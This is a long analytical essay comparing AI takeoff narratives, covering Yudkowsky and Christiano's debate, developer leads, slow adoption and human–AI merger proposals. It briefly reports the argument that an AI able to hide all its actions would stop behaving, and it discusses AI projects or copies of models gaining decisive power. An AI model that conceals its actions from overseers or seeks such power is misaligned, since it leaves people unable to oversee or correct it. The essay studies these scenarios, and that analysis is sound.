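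Measuring jumps in years also makes the study less relevant to AI than it looks. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the tallest structures had taken 7,000 years to grow from 5 metres to 13, so a century of progress at that rate was about 11 centimetres. AI moves so quickly that a model only one year ahead of the trend could give its owner an enormous advantage, yet it would not have counted as a jump in the study. The results are good evidence that technologies rarely jump far ahead of their trend, but much weaker evidence that no project could get dangerously far ahead in a fast-moving field.

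One of Grace's trends shows why it is risky to extrapolate paths like the one in the table above. The size of British warships followed an increasingly steep curve that, if extended, would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. But it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

### Smooth progress with sudden effects

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then debated it in a chat they later published (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that its effects will be only slightly smaller. He argues that an invention can share nearly all its ideas with a predecessor that achieved almost nothing. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was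 already close to that point but produced hardly any power.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. The AI transforms society when the same rate of improvement takes it from 66 to 200.

Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why weaker AI might leave little trace in the economy. The first is bureaucracy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour saves almost no time when approval takes so long. The second is deception. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions would behave, because it would expect to be caught, but one that could hide everything might not. He therefore expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, so the stages in the middle rows of the table would never happen.

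This is another reason to distrust output as a measure of takeoff, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that AI itself improves gradually. A developer can put a new model to work on its own research without asking any regulator, so AI could speed up AI research for years even if hospitals and building sites hardly changed.

The two also disagreed about what the leap from apes to humans shows. Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so there was room for a small change to make a huge difference. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years and then remembers to hire a sales team. Yudkowsky replies that the leap still proves that such small changes exist, whatever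 evolution was selecting for. He is right, but Christiano's argument is stronger, because the example gives no reason to think that a crowded industry would overlook such a change until very late.

Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. In his scenario, AI at some point doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again perhaps six months later, then again three months after that, and so on. If AI's contribution grows smoothly, he argues, it should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, which means a doubling time of about a year. He questions why AI would overtake them only once it was doubling its abilities every ten seconds.

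Yudkowsky again answered with the example of the reactor, where raising *k* from 0.999 to 1.001 is enough to start a runaway reaction. A feedback loop can therefore start suddenly but may still run slowly, because a cycle of AI research may include a training run that lasts months.

Christiano also predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and a large increase in programming speed well before any superintelligence. Coding assistants have developed much as he said, through a long series of better versions. He allowed for one route to a hard takeoff, in which people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, and then one day change their minds. A ban on using AI for AI research could therefore be dangerous if it lapsed suddenly after AI had become much more capable in other ways.

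### How far ahead the leading developers are

If Christiano and Hanson are right, rivals should never be far behind the leader. In 2026 this was true of the models companies had released. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score of AI ability. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and then back to OpenAI. OpenAI's main model had been gaining about one point a month since August 2025, so the three points between first and fourth place equalled about three months of progress at that rate.

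Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how quickly everyone else catches up. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models on the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer gaps in some fields, with about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The British government's AI institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

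These figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Benchmarks that a developer chooses itself deserve even more caution. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 12 on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

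A delay measured in months can also understate the gap in ability, because it doesn't count how far the leaders have advanced since they were at the follower's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another index, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, only 3.4 months after a closed model reached that score. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

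None of these comparisons covers unreleased models. Epoch AI lists one, a mathematics assistant from Google, but has no score for it. If a leading company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer releases its own at once, a public gap of four months is really seven. If the leading companies are all holding back equally good models, the gaps between them are no larger than they seem, but outsiders can't check. Secrecy would matter most during an intelligence explosion, because the models that speed up research would be the unreleased ones. It would also slow down the followers, who can train their own models on a leading model's answers only once it is public.

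### How large a lead would be decisive

Even a soft takeoff might end with one project in charge. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a great power 30 years ahead of the others during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times as fast, Kokotajlo estimates that a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be enough. Nobody has a three-year lead. However, the leading companies are already at least 0.3 years (just under four months) ahead of the open-weight models, though not clearly ahead of each other.

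In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. The scaling is crude in any case, because factories and armies would not necessarily speed up as much as research, and a company with a lead in AI lacks the territory and weapons of a great power.

Christiano's rough schedule gives another way to judge the size of a lead. In the table below, AI has just doubled the speed of research at the leading project, and the speed doubles again after six months, then after three more, and so on. Each rival follows the same path some months later and learns nothing from the leader. Speeds are multiples of the speed of research before AI helped.

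| Months from the start | Leader | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 6 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| About 11 | 32 | 14 | 5 | 1.9 |

In less than a year, a rival four months behind falls to under a sixth of the leader's speed, while a rival one month behind still works at nearly half. Several projects can stay competitive as long as the lead is shorter than the time the leader needs to double its speed. Once the lead covers several doublings, only copying or outside intervention can close it. Gaps of three to seven months therefore allow a soft takeoff if AI makes research only a few times faster, or if rivals keep learning from the leader. But one project can pull far ahead if the doublings keep getting shorter and the leader can keep its methods secret.

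## The slow spread narrative: powerful AI without an explosion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their version of the slow spread narrative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter about as much. But they think the transformation will take decades and that people can stay in control of AI throughout, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising it. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities. They also decline to predict what comes afterwards, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

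In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. Interest in their essay surged that year when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but they warned that readers persuaded by the disappointment might have misunderstood the argument. They said that a breakthrough the next day likewise should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

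### Four stages between a new method and a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products. They divide the last stage into learning to use a tool and reorganising a firm around it, because the first is much easier. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

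| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Good ideas are hard to find and test |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Products have to work reliably |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals create simple apps | Users need time to learn |
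| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation of software | Many people have to change what they do together |

More capable AI does little to speed up the last stage. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better systems exist and the delay is enormously expensive.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. One of the pair's examples, which Prospect also discusses, is software that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A widely used American product looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in a hospital. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. After that experience, a hospital will reasonably want a long trial before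 it trusts another product.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the last step of the hard takeoff argument, in which a lead in intelligence becomes power over the world. Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) after this point. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can do vastly more than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools. Since AI is another such tool, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI. They expect it to far outperform those people at few real-world tasks, although it already does so at chess.

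They make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that enormous amounts of calculation don't help much in forecasting, as they do in chess. Good teams with simple software already get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow.

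This is a sound objection to the idea that a clever enough program could do anything, but AI systems can use tools too. Thousands of copies of a model, with bank accounts and contractors, could gain power as companies do, without any one copy being a genius. People decide whether to give them the bank accounts. The guide describes many of the limits on AI's power as external to the systems and adds that they should be external, so the thesis is partly a recommendation. A firm that gives its AI more authority to keep up with a competitor removes one of those limits, and the argument about tools doesn't rule that out.

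### Why electric factories took forty years

The historical case rests mainly on electricity. Usable electric motors arrived in the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s, according to *AI as Normal Technology*.

A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, and the shafts had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many owners first went electric by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and changing nothing else. These early conversions brought little advantage, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The big gains came once each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the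 work. That required new layouts, often new buildings, and workers with different training, and few owners would scrap a working factory to make those changes.

The gains from steam were slow to arrive as well. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came to Britain only after 1830. One reason is that gains in a small part of the economy add little to total output. If the trades that use steam make up 2% of the economy and become 10% more productive in a year, they add only 0.2%. The other reason is that using steam meant reorganising work and moving workers into factories.

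The comparison is good evidence that a useful invention can take decades to have much effect on productivity, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. AI reaches most offices through computers they already own, and it can write some of the software that connects it to a firm's other systems, whereas a motor could not help an owner redesign the factory. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from old ones, which may be quicker than converting the old ones. But AI companies are finding that adoption takes a lot of human work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they have worked with farmers on advice about spraying pesticides.

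### Adoption and productivity in late 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes these figures but disputes the essay's conclusion. The figures explain why AI had barely affected the economy. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%.

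AI use was wider by late 2026 but still mostly light. A quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

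These numbers are what one would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor were right. A quarter of businesses is a large share just four years after the release of ChatGPT, but a business can count as a user without reorganising anything. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. He had just spent a few weeks away for his wedding and found that it would have been easy not to think about AI at all.

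The other narratives are also consistent with these figures. Yudkowsky expects an ordinary economy until shortly before the end, and Christiano's soft takeoff also begins with ordinary growth. The figures show that AI has not yet transformed the economy, which few people dispute. They would be more informative if they stayed this low for another ten years while the models kept improving.

It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from organisations and how much from the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did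 match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The gap between two models with similar benchmark scores supports Narayanan and Kapoor's long-standing complaint that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. But the trial also weakens the case for blaming slow adoption on organisations. Epoch AI is a small group of AI specialists with no regulator to satisfy and strong reasons to use the models, and it still found them inadequate. Some firms that gain little from AI presumably have the same problem. A better model could solve it much sooner than an old factory could be replaced.

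### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics changed far more quickly than offices did. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, followed in November, also with AI.

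In early December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That pace was 16 times the previous record of four in a year. Counterexamples, which might have been an easier kind of result, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

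These results refute the view that AI would spread slowly because it would improve slowly. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in August 2026 that they expected quick progress wherever success is easy to verify. The results still make it harder to believe that chess is a rare exception. Mathematical research was not one of their two test cases, but it is much more demanding than a board game, and AI changed what the field could solve within months.

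This is partly because three of the four stages hardly apply. A proof is useful to mathematicians as soon as someone has checked it, with no product to build and no workforce to retrain. Computers can do the checking, and about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for that purpose, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A new drug, by contrast, needs trials, a factory and doctors willing to prescribe it.

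This helps explain why many people, as Cotra observes, expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, within a few years but expect the physical world to change slowly. Some of them may mean a weaker kind of AI by the term. Cotra thinks that those who expect AGI within a year or two are often forecasting a milder version, which makes the gap they expect between AGI and superintelligence look longer than it would under a stronger definition. Slow change is unsurprising if AGI means models like the ones Epoch AI tested. But if it means AI that can do all the intellectual work of every scientist, people who expect slow change have to explain why laboratories and factories would hold progress to nearly its old pace.

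### Does slow adoption outside AI companies matter inside them?

Most of the barriers that slow AI adoption in hospitals are weak or absent in AI companies. Their researchers already know how to work with AI, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than harming a patient. In the Census figures, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all businesses. Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's account that the use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, grew rapidly among its researchers that year. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that automation would raise each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, beginning within a year or two.

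Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore poor evidence that AI research will stay slow. Narayanan and Kapoor now seem to allow for this more than they did. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because a better design could not remove the bottlenecks outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This concession makes the prediction of slow change depend on what happens in a few laboratories. Narayanan still told the audience that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that he was not very worried about self-improvement. The other essays he and Kapoor published in 2026 mostly extend the framework, for example to lawyers and software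 engineers, whom they do not expect AI to replace.

They have also begun to test AI research directly. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to list their main questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals on the first day and never changed course after that. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats. Both spent less than half of their budget for AI use.

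Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents failed in much the same way as the models in Epoch AI's trial, by settling too early and misjudging what was worth pursuing. A commenter on the post suggested that some failures, such as the unspent budget, might come from the software that directs the agent rather than the model. If so, developers may be able to fix them fairly soon.

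How much the remaining human work matters depends on its share of the total. Narayanan and Kapoor invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose AI does its share of research a hundred times as fast as people would. If that share is half the work, research goes about twice as fast. If it is 90%, research goes nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes 50 times as fast. Someone who correctly sees that little has changed with AI doing half of a laboratory's work could therefore still misjudge what will happen when AI does nearly all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the returns would be dramatic if the bottlenecks were easy to remove, but they doubt that this will be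 the case. The philosopher David Thorstad has separate reasons for expecting research to get harder.

The outside world can still slow an AI company down, mainly through what the company has to buy. A shortage of chips, electricity or sometimes data from physical experiments can hold up research that AI would otherwise speed up. The company also needs money, and customers who take decades to reorganise may not pay it enough in time to fund the next data centre.

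## The merger narrative: people become part of the superhuman intelligence

In the merger narrative, human minds and machines join so closely that the superhuman intelligence includes people. In the other three narratives, AI stays separate from the people who build it, buy it or lose control of it. Supporters of the merger narrative mostly accept that machines will far outperform an unaided human, but they don't expect humans to stay unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, but they have in mind a person supervising a tool, whereas in a merger the tool eventually does much of the person's thinking.

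### A partnership for the meantime

In 1960, using a computer meant describing the problem to a programmer and waiting days for a printout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to think together in real time, as dependent on each other as a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think. He once spent hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see what they meant. He proposed that computers do the clerical work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

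One man's diary is weak evidence, but the 85% figure gives a rough idea of how much such a partnership could achieve. By Amdahl's law, a computer that did that 85% instantly would let Licklider work about 6.7 times as fast. Any further speedup would require the machine to take over some of the judgement. Licklider more or less accepted that this would happen. He conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone and presented symbiosis as the best arrangement until then. He suggested that people might have 15 years to use it, but added that it could be 10 or 500.

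The engineer Engelbart (1962) was more ambitious in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as a single system, and thought that native intelligence rarely limited what people could do. His example was an architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" checks whether sunlight from the windows will dazzle passing drivers. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first, beginning with a system to help people write computer programs, and to use the added ability to find the next ones. This feedback loop closely resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that it includes a trained person.

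### Kurzweil's extra layers of cortex

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the partnership into a physical union. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he keeps the two dates he is known for. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some people by text and try to tell which is which. He also predicts that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times, and he calls this merger the singularity. He expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt, so only those who had not merged would be unable to keep up with the change.

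Kurzweil's mechanism would extend the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles language and abstract thought. In an interview with Fortune (2013), he predicted that in the 2030s computerised devices the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect it to the cloud. Miles reports in *Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil expects engineers to make these devices from strands of DNA. They would link the top layers of the neocortex to simulated neurons in data centres, which would act as further layers and allow thoughts more abstract than a brain can manage alone. The biological part of the neocortex would stay the same size while the part in the cloud grew.

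Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time this link exists, and the whole mind to have grown "many millions-fold" by 2045. He estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 16 months. If the link opens in 2030, the part in the cloud starts at 2,000 times the brain's capacity, and spending stays constant, that part would reach nearly 5 million times the brain's capacity by 2045. If the link opened in 2039 instead, it would reach only about 45,000 times by 2045. Kurzweil's forecast would therefore hold only if the link opened early in the 2030s or spending on computers rose greatly.

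His record on computing is good. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the sequel as in 2005, which fits the 16-month doubling. When he first predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, many observers thought the idea absurd, but by 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his prediction. But cheaper computing does not produce a device that can reach a neuron through a blood vessel and exchange signals with it safely. The neuroscientist David Linden has objected that the gaps in brain tissue are too small for such devices to move through, and that data about the brain is accumulating much faster than understanding of it.

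### Altman's merge and Musk's implant

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman reported that people in Silicon Valley often guessed the year when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. Altman thought the merger had already begun, since phones told people what to do and social media determined how they felt, while people kept improving the algorithms. He wanted it to go further because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and he thought people and AI would have nothing to fight over if they became one team. Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over control.

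Altman has continued to describe the merger as gradual. In June 2025, according to TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that the company was investing in a new laboratory for brain–computer interfaces, devices that send signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer to the brain. Altman co-founded the laboratory in a personal capacity. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay. The two are compatible only if a person whom technology has changed beyond recognition counts as augmented rather than replaced.

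Elon Musk launched the implant company Neuralink in 2016 with the stated aim of getting ahead of superhuman intelligence, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). He repeated this aim while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, describing Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Fortune, 2026). The company's own marketing is medical, and its website offers to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*.

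The implants have arrived later than Musk predicted. In 2019 he hoped to put the first one in a person the following year. *The Merge*, Vance's story for LIFE magazine, dates the operation to January 2024. The patient was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about it. The implant restores an ability that most people have in their hands, which is much less than adding an extra layer of cortex. According to Fortune (2017), Musk also said that people without disabilities might be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. Neuralink was still running clinical trials in 2026.

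Both men run AI companies, and both have founded companies that could profit if people decide they need an implant to keep up with AI. Their financial interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to examine their arguments closely.

### Four things people call a merger

Writers use the word "merger" for at least four different things.

| Form | What connects to what | What the biological brain still does |
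|---|---|---|
| Close everyday use of AI | A person's eyes, ears and hands to an AI, through a screen or by voice | All of its own thinking, with outside advice |
| Brain–computer interface | Neurons to a computer, through electrodes or smaller devices | Shares the thinking with the computer |
| Biological enhancement | Nothing to a machine; altered genes or other treatments improve the brain itself | All of the thinking, and better |
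| Whole brain emulation | A detailed scan of a particular brain to a computer that runs a model of it | Nothing in the finished model |

Biological enhancement is a merger only in a loose sense. Vinge listed it as a separate route to superhuman intelligence, and Altman's essay mentions that a genetically enhanced species might surpass people. It is also slow, since a child with altered genes takes about twenty years to grow up. Whole brain emulation is also a loose fit, because the result is entirely software. It would have human memories and habits, but its owner could copy it or speed it up like any other program.

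The line between everyday use and an implant is harder to draw. In Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil says it is arbitrary whether a device that extends the brain is inside the body, and Musk thinks of phones and computers as a layer people have already added to their minds. They are probably right about looking up facts. But people can put a phone down, and they can read its advice before deciding whether to believe it. An implant that sends signals into the brain might change a person's mood or intention directly, without giving them a chance to evaluate the influence first.

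Altman's definition of merging is so broad that it would include becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Billions of people may merge in that sense without becoming part of any superhuman intelligence. The narrative describes more than heavy use of AI only if the combined system would perform worse at some task without the person.

### Staying able to compete

Musk's case for merging begins with how slowly people communicate. In 2017 he said that people have to compress the concepts in their brains into "this incredibly low data rate called speech or typing". A direct link would be faster. Without one, Teslarati reports, he expects robots to do more and more jobs better than people can, until people are the "house cats" of AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to see how people will keep control of the world without fusing with machines more quickly,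 and that the alternative, strict limits on AI, would take an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion.

However, a faster link helps only if the machine gains something by waiting for the person. If a decision takes one second of machine thought and ten seconds of human thought, the pair makes one decision every 11 seconds, while a machine working alone makes 11 in that time. By Kurzweil's own numbers, the part in the cloud would have 2,000 times the capacity of the brain. The brain would then supply about 0.05% of the total, and a competitor could leave it out and lose almost nothing. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, also thought that people who wanted to match the machines in the long run would probably have to give up their biological core altogether.

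A defender can reply that the share of work people do is the wrong measure. The head of a large company does a tiny fraction of its work but still decides what the work is for, which is roughly the role Licklider gave to people. This is a good answer to the question of who is in charge, but it doesn't help much with competition, because a rival with no slow human at its head might still win. For merged people to compete, they would need to contribute judgement that machines lack, or governments would have to restrict machines that work alone.

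The order of events is also a problem, because Kurzweil expects engineers to build the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". Superhuman AI would then exist before the merger, and people would have to live with it for some years as ordinary humans. If that AI is safe enough to trust with brain surgery, something other than the merger must have made it safe. Supporters could answer that governments should restrict the most capable AI until the interfaces are ready, but *Humanity's Next Leap* aims to avoid such limits.

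### Keeping human values inside the system

Merging might also be a way to make sure that whatever holds power still cares about people. The argument is that if nobody knows how to give a machine human values, one can start with a human who already has them. Altman wants a single team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Kurzweil writes that AI will be an extension of ourselves rather than a competitor, and Musk suggested that an interface might solve the "control problem".

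However, the link also lets the system influence the person. As evidence that the merge had begun, Altman cited algorithms that were already steering people, himself included. He described getting "extremely addicted to the internet" and struggling to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. A person with a much faster connection to a much more capable system may take on the system's values instead of giving it human ones. An observer would still see a human in the loop who seemed content with every decision.

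Altman did manage to fight his addiction, with real effort. Social media algorithms also serve advertisers, whereas a merged system could serve its user, but that depends on who runs the machine part. Musk says in Axios' *Elon Musk* that he wants to democratise intelligence so that governments and large corporations don't monopolise it "in a purely digital form". But in Kurzweil's design nearly all of the enlarged mind sits in the cloud, in practice in data centres owned by a large corporation, which could change the terms of service covering most of a customer's thinking.

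Even a person who stays fully in charge after merging brings only their own values, and plenty of people have been tyrants. The people who merge first will probably be rich, which is why Vinge's early reader worried about a sinister elite. Altman's hope that everyone on the team will care about everyone else depends on human nature as much as on technology.

### Steps that people can accept or refuse

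A merger would at least give people time to decide, because each step would be small enough for them to try it, watch what happens to others and refuse. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe intelligence "escaping the constraints of biology" as a continuous process that began with the first toolmakers about 2.5 million years ago. They prefer the term "intelligence expansion" to "intelligence explosion" and imagine a future in which ordinary people, cyborgs and machines live by different worldviews and cooperate only if they want to.

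Altman, who also expects the merger to happen in small steps, pointed out that gradual processes "are hard to notice". Nobody voted on whether smartphones should become necessary for banking or finding work. Competition also makes an implant harder to refuse. The more accurate Musk's warning about house cats is, the less free people are to refuse, because they would lose a job or a say in how the world runs. A supporter of merging can't easily claim that people must keep up and also promise that they may stay as they are.

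Veitas and Weinbaum answer that if technology creates abundance and removes the need to compete for resources, people who refuse to merge will still live well. They may be right, but abundance would also remove most of the economic reason to merge, and it would have to arrive before the pressure to merge does. A more practical reply is that medical patients will take the early steps. Arbaugh knew he would get the worst implant Neuralink ever made, but he had a strong reason to accept the risk. Other people can learn something from his experience about what the device does, but much less about a labour market in which half the applicants have one.

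### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of our species. Whether that is a death or only a change depends partly on whether the individuals who merge survive it. Philosophers have a standard thought experiment for this, and Chalmers gives a clear version. Surgeons replace 1% of the brain of a man called Dave with circuits that do exactly the same job. They replace another 1% every month, and after 100 months no biological brain is left. Chalmers's argument that Dave survives has three steps:

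1. Replacing 1% of Dave's brain does not turn him into someone else.
2. If no single replacement does so, a hundred of them in a row don't either.
3. So the system at the end is Dave.

The same reasoning would also prove that a heap of sand is still a heap after every grain has been removed one at a time, so it can't settle the question on its own. Chalmers also argues that if the circuits could not support experience, Dave's experience would have to fade or vanish during the replacement, yet he would still insist that he felt fine, because the circuits produce the same behaviour as the neurons did. Chalmers finds that implausible. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but less sure about a scan that makes a copy all at once, since the original could still be alive.

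Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion by treating a person as an evolving pattern rather than a particular set of molecules. He expects most people to become software gradually, as implants take over more and more of what their brains do.

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging could instead end the person. Nobody knows whether chips can be conscious. If they can't, each chip that replaces part of the brain would remove a little of someone's inner life while their behaviour carries on. She also thinks Kurzweil's view that the self is a pattern is flawed, because two computers could run the same pattern at once and they can't both be the original person. Requiring the pattern to continue along a single path through space and time would exclude the duplicates, but it would also rule out sending a mind to a computer as a file.

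Schneider's worry about enhancement seems the most relevant to a merger. Dave's circuits copy his neurons exactly, but people would merge in order to think in ways their old brains could not. Anyone who holds that a person is a pattern has to say how much the pattern can change before it becomes a different person, and Kurzweil wants to enlarge it millions of times. Schneider suggests testing chips by replacing a small part of the brain and asking the person whether anything is missing. That might catch a bad chip, but a person whose chip perfectly imitated the neurons would say nothing was missing even if something was.

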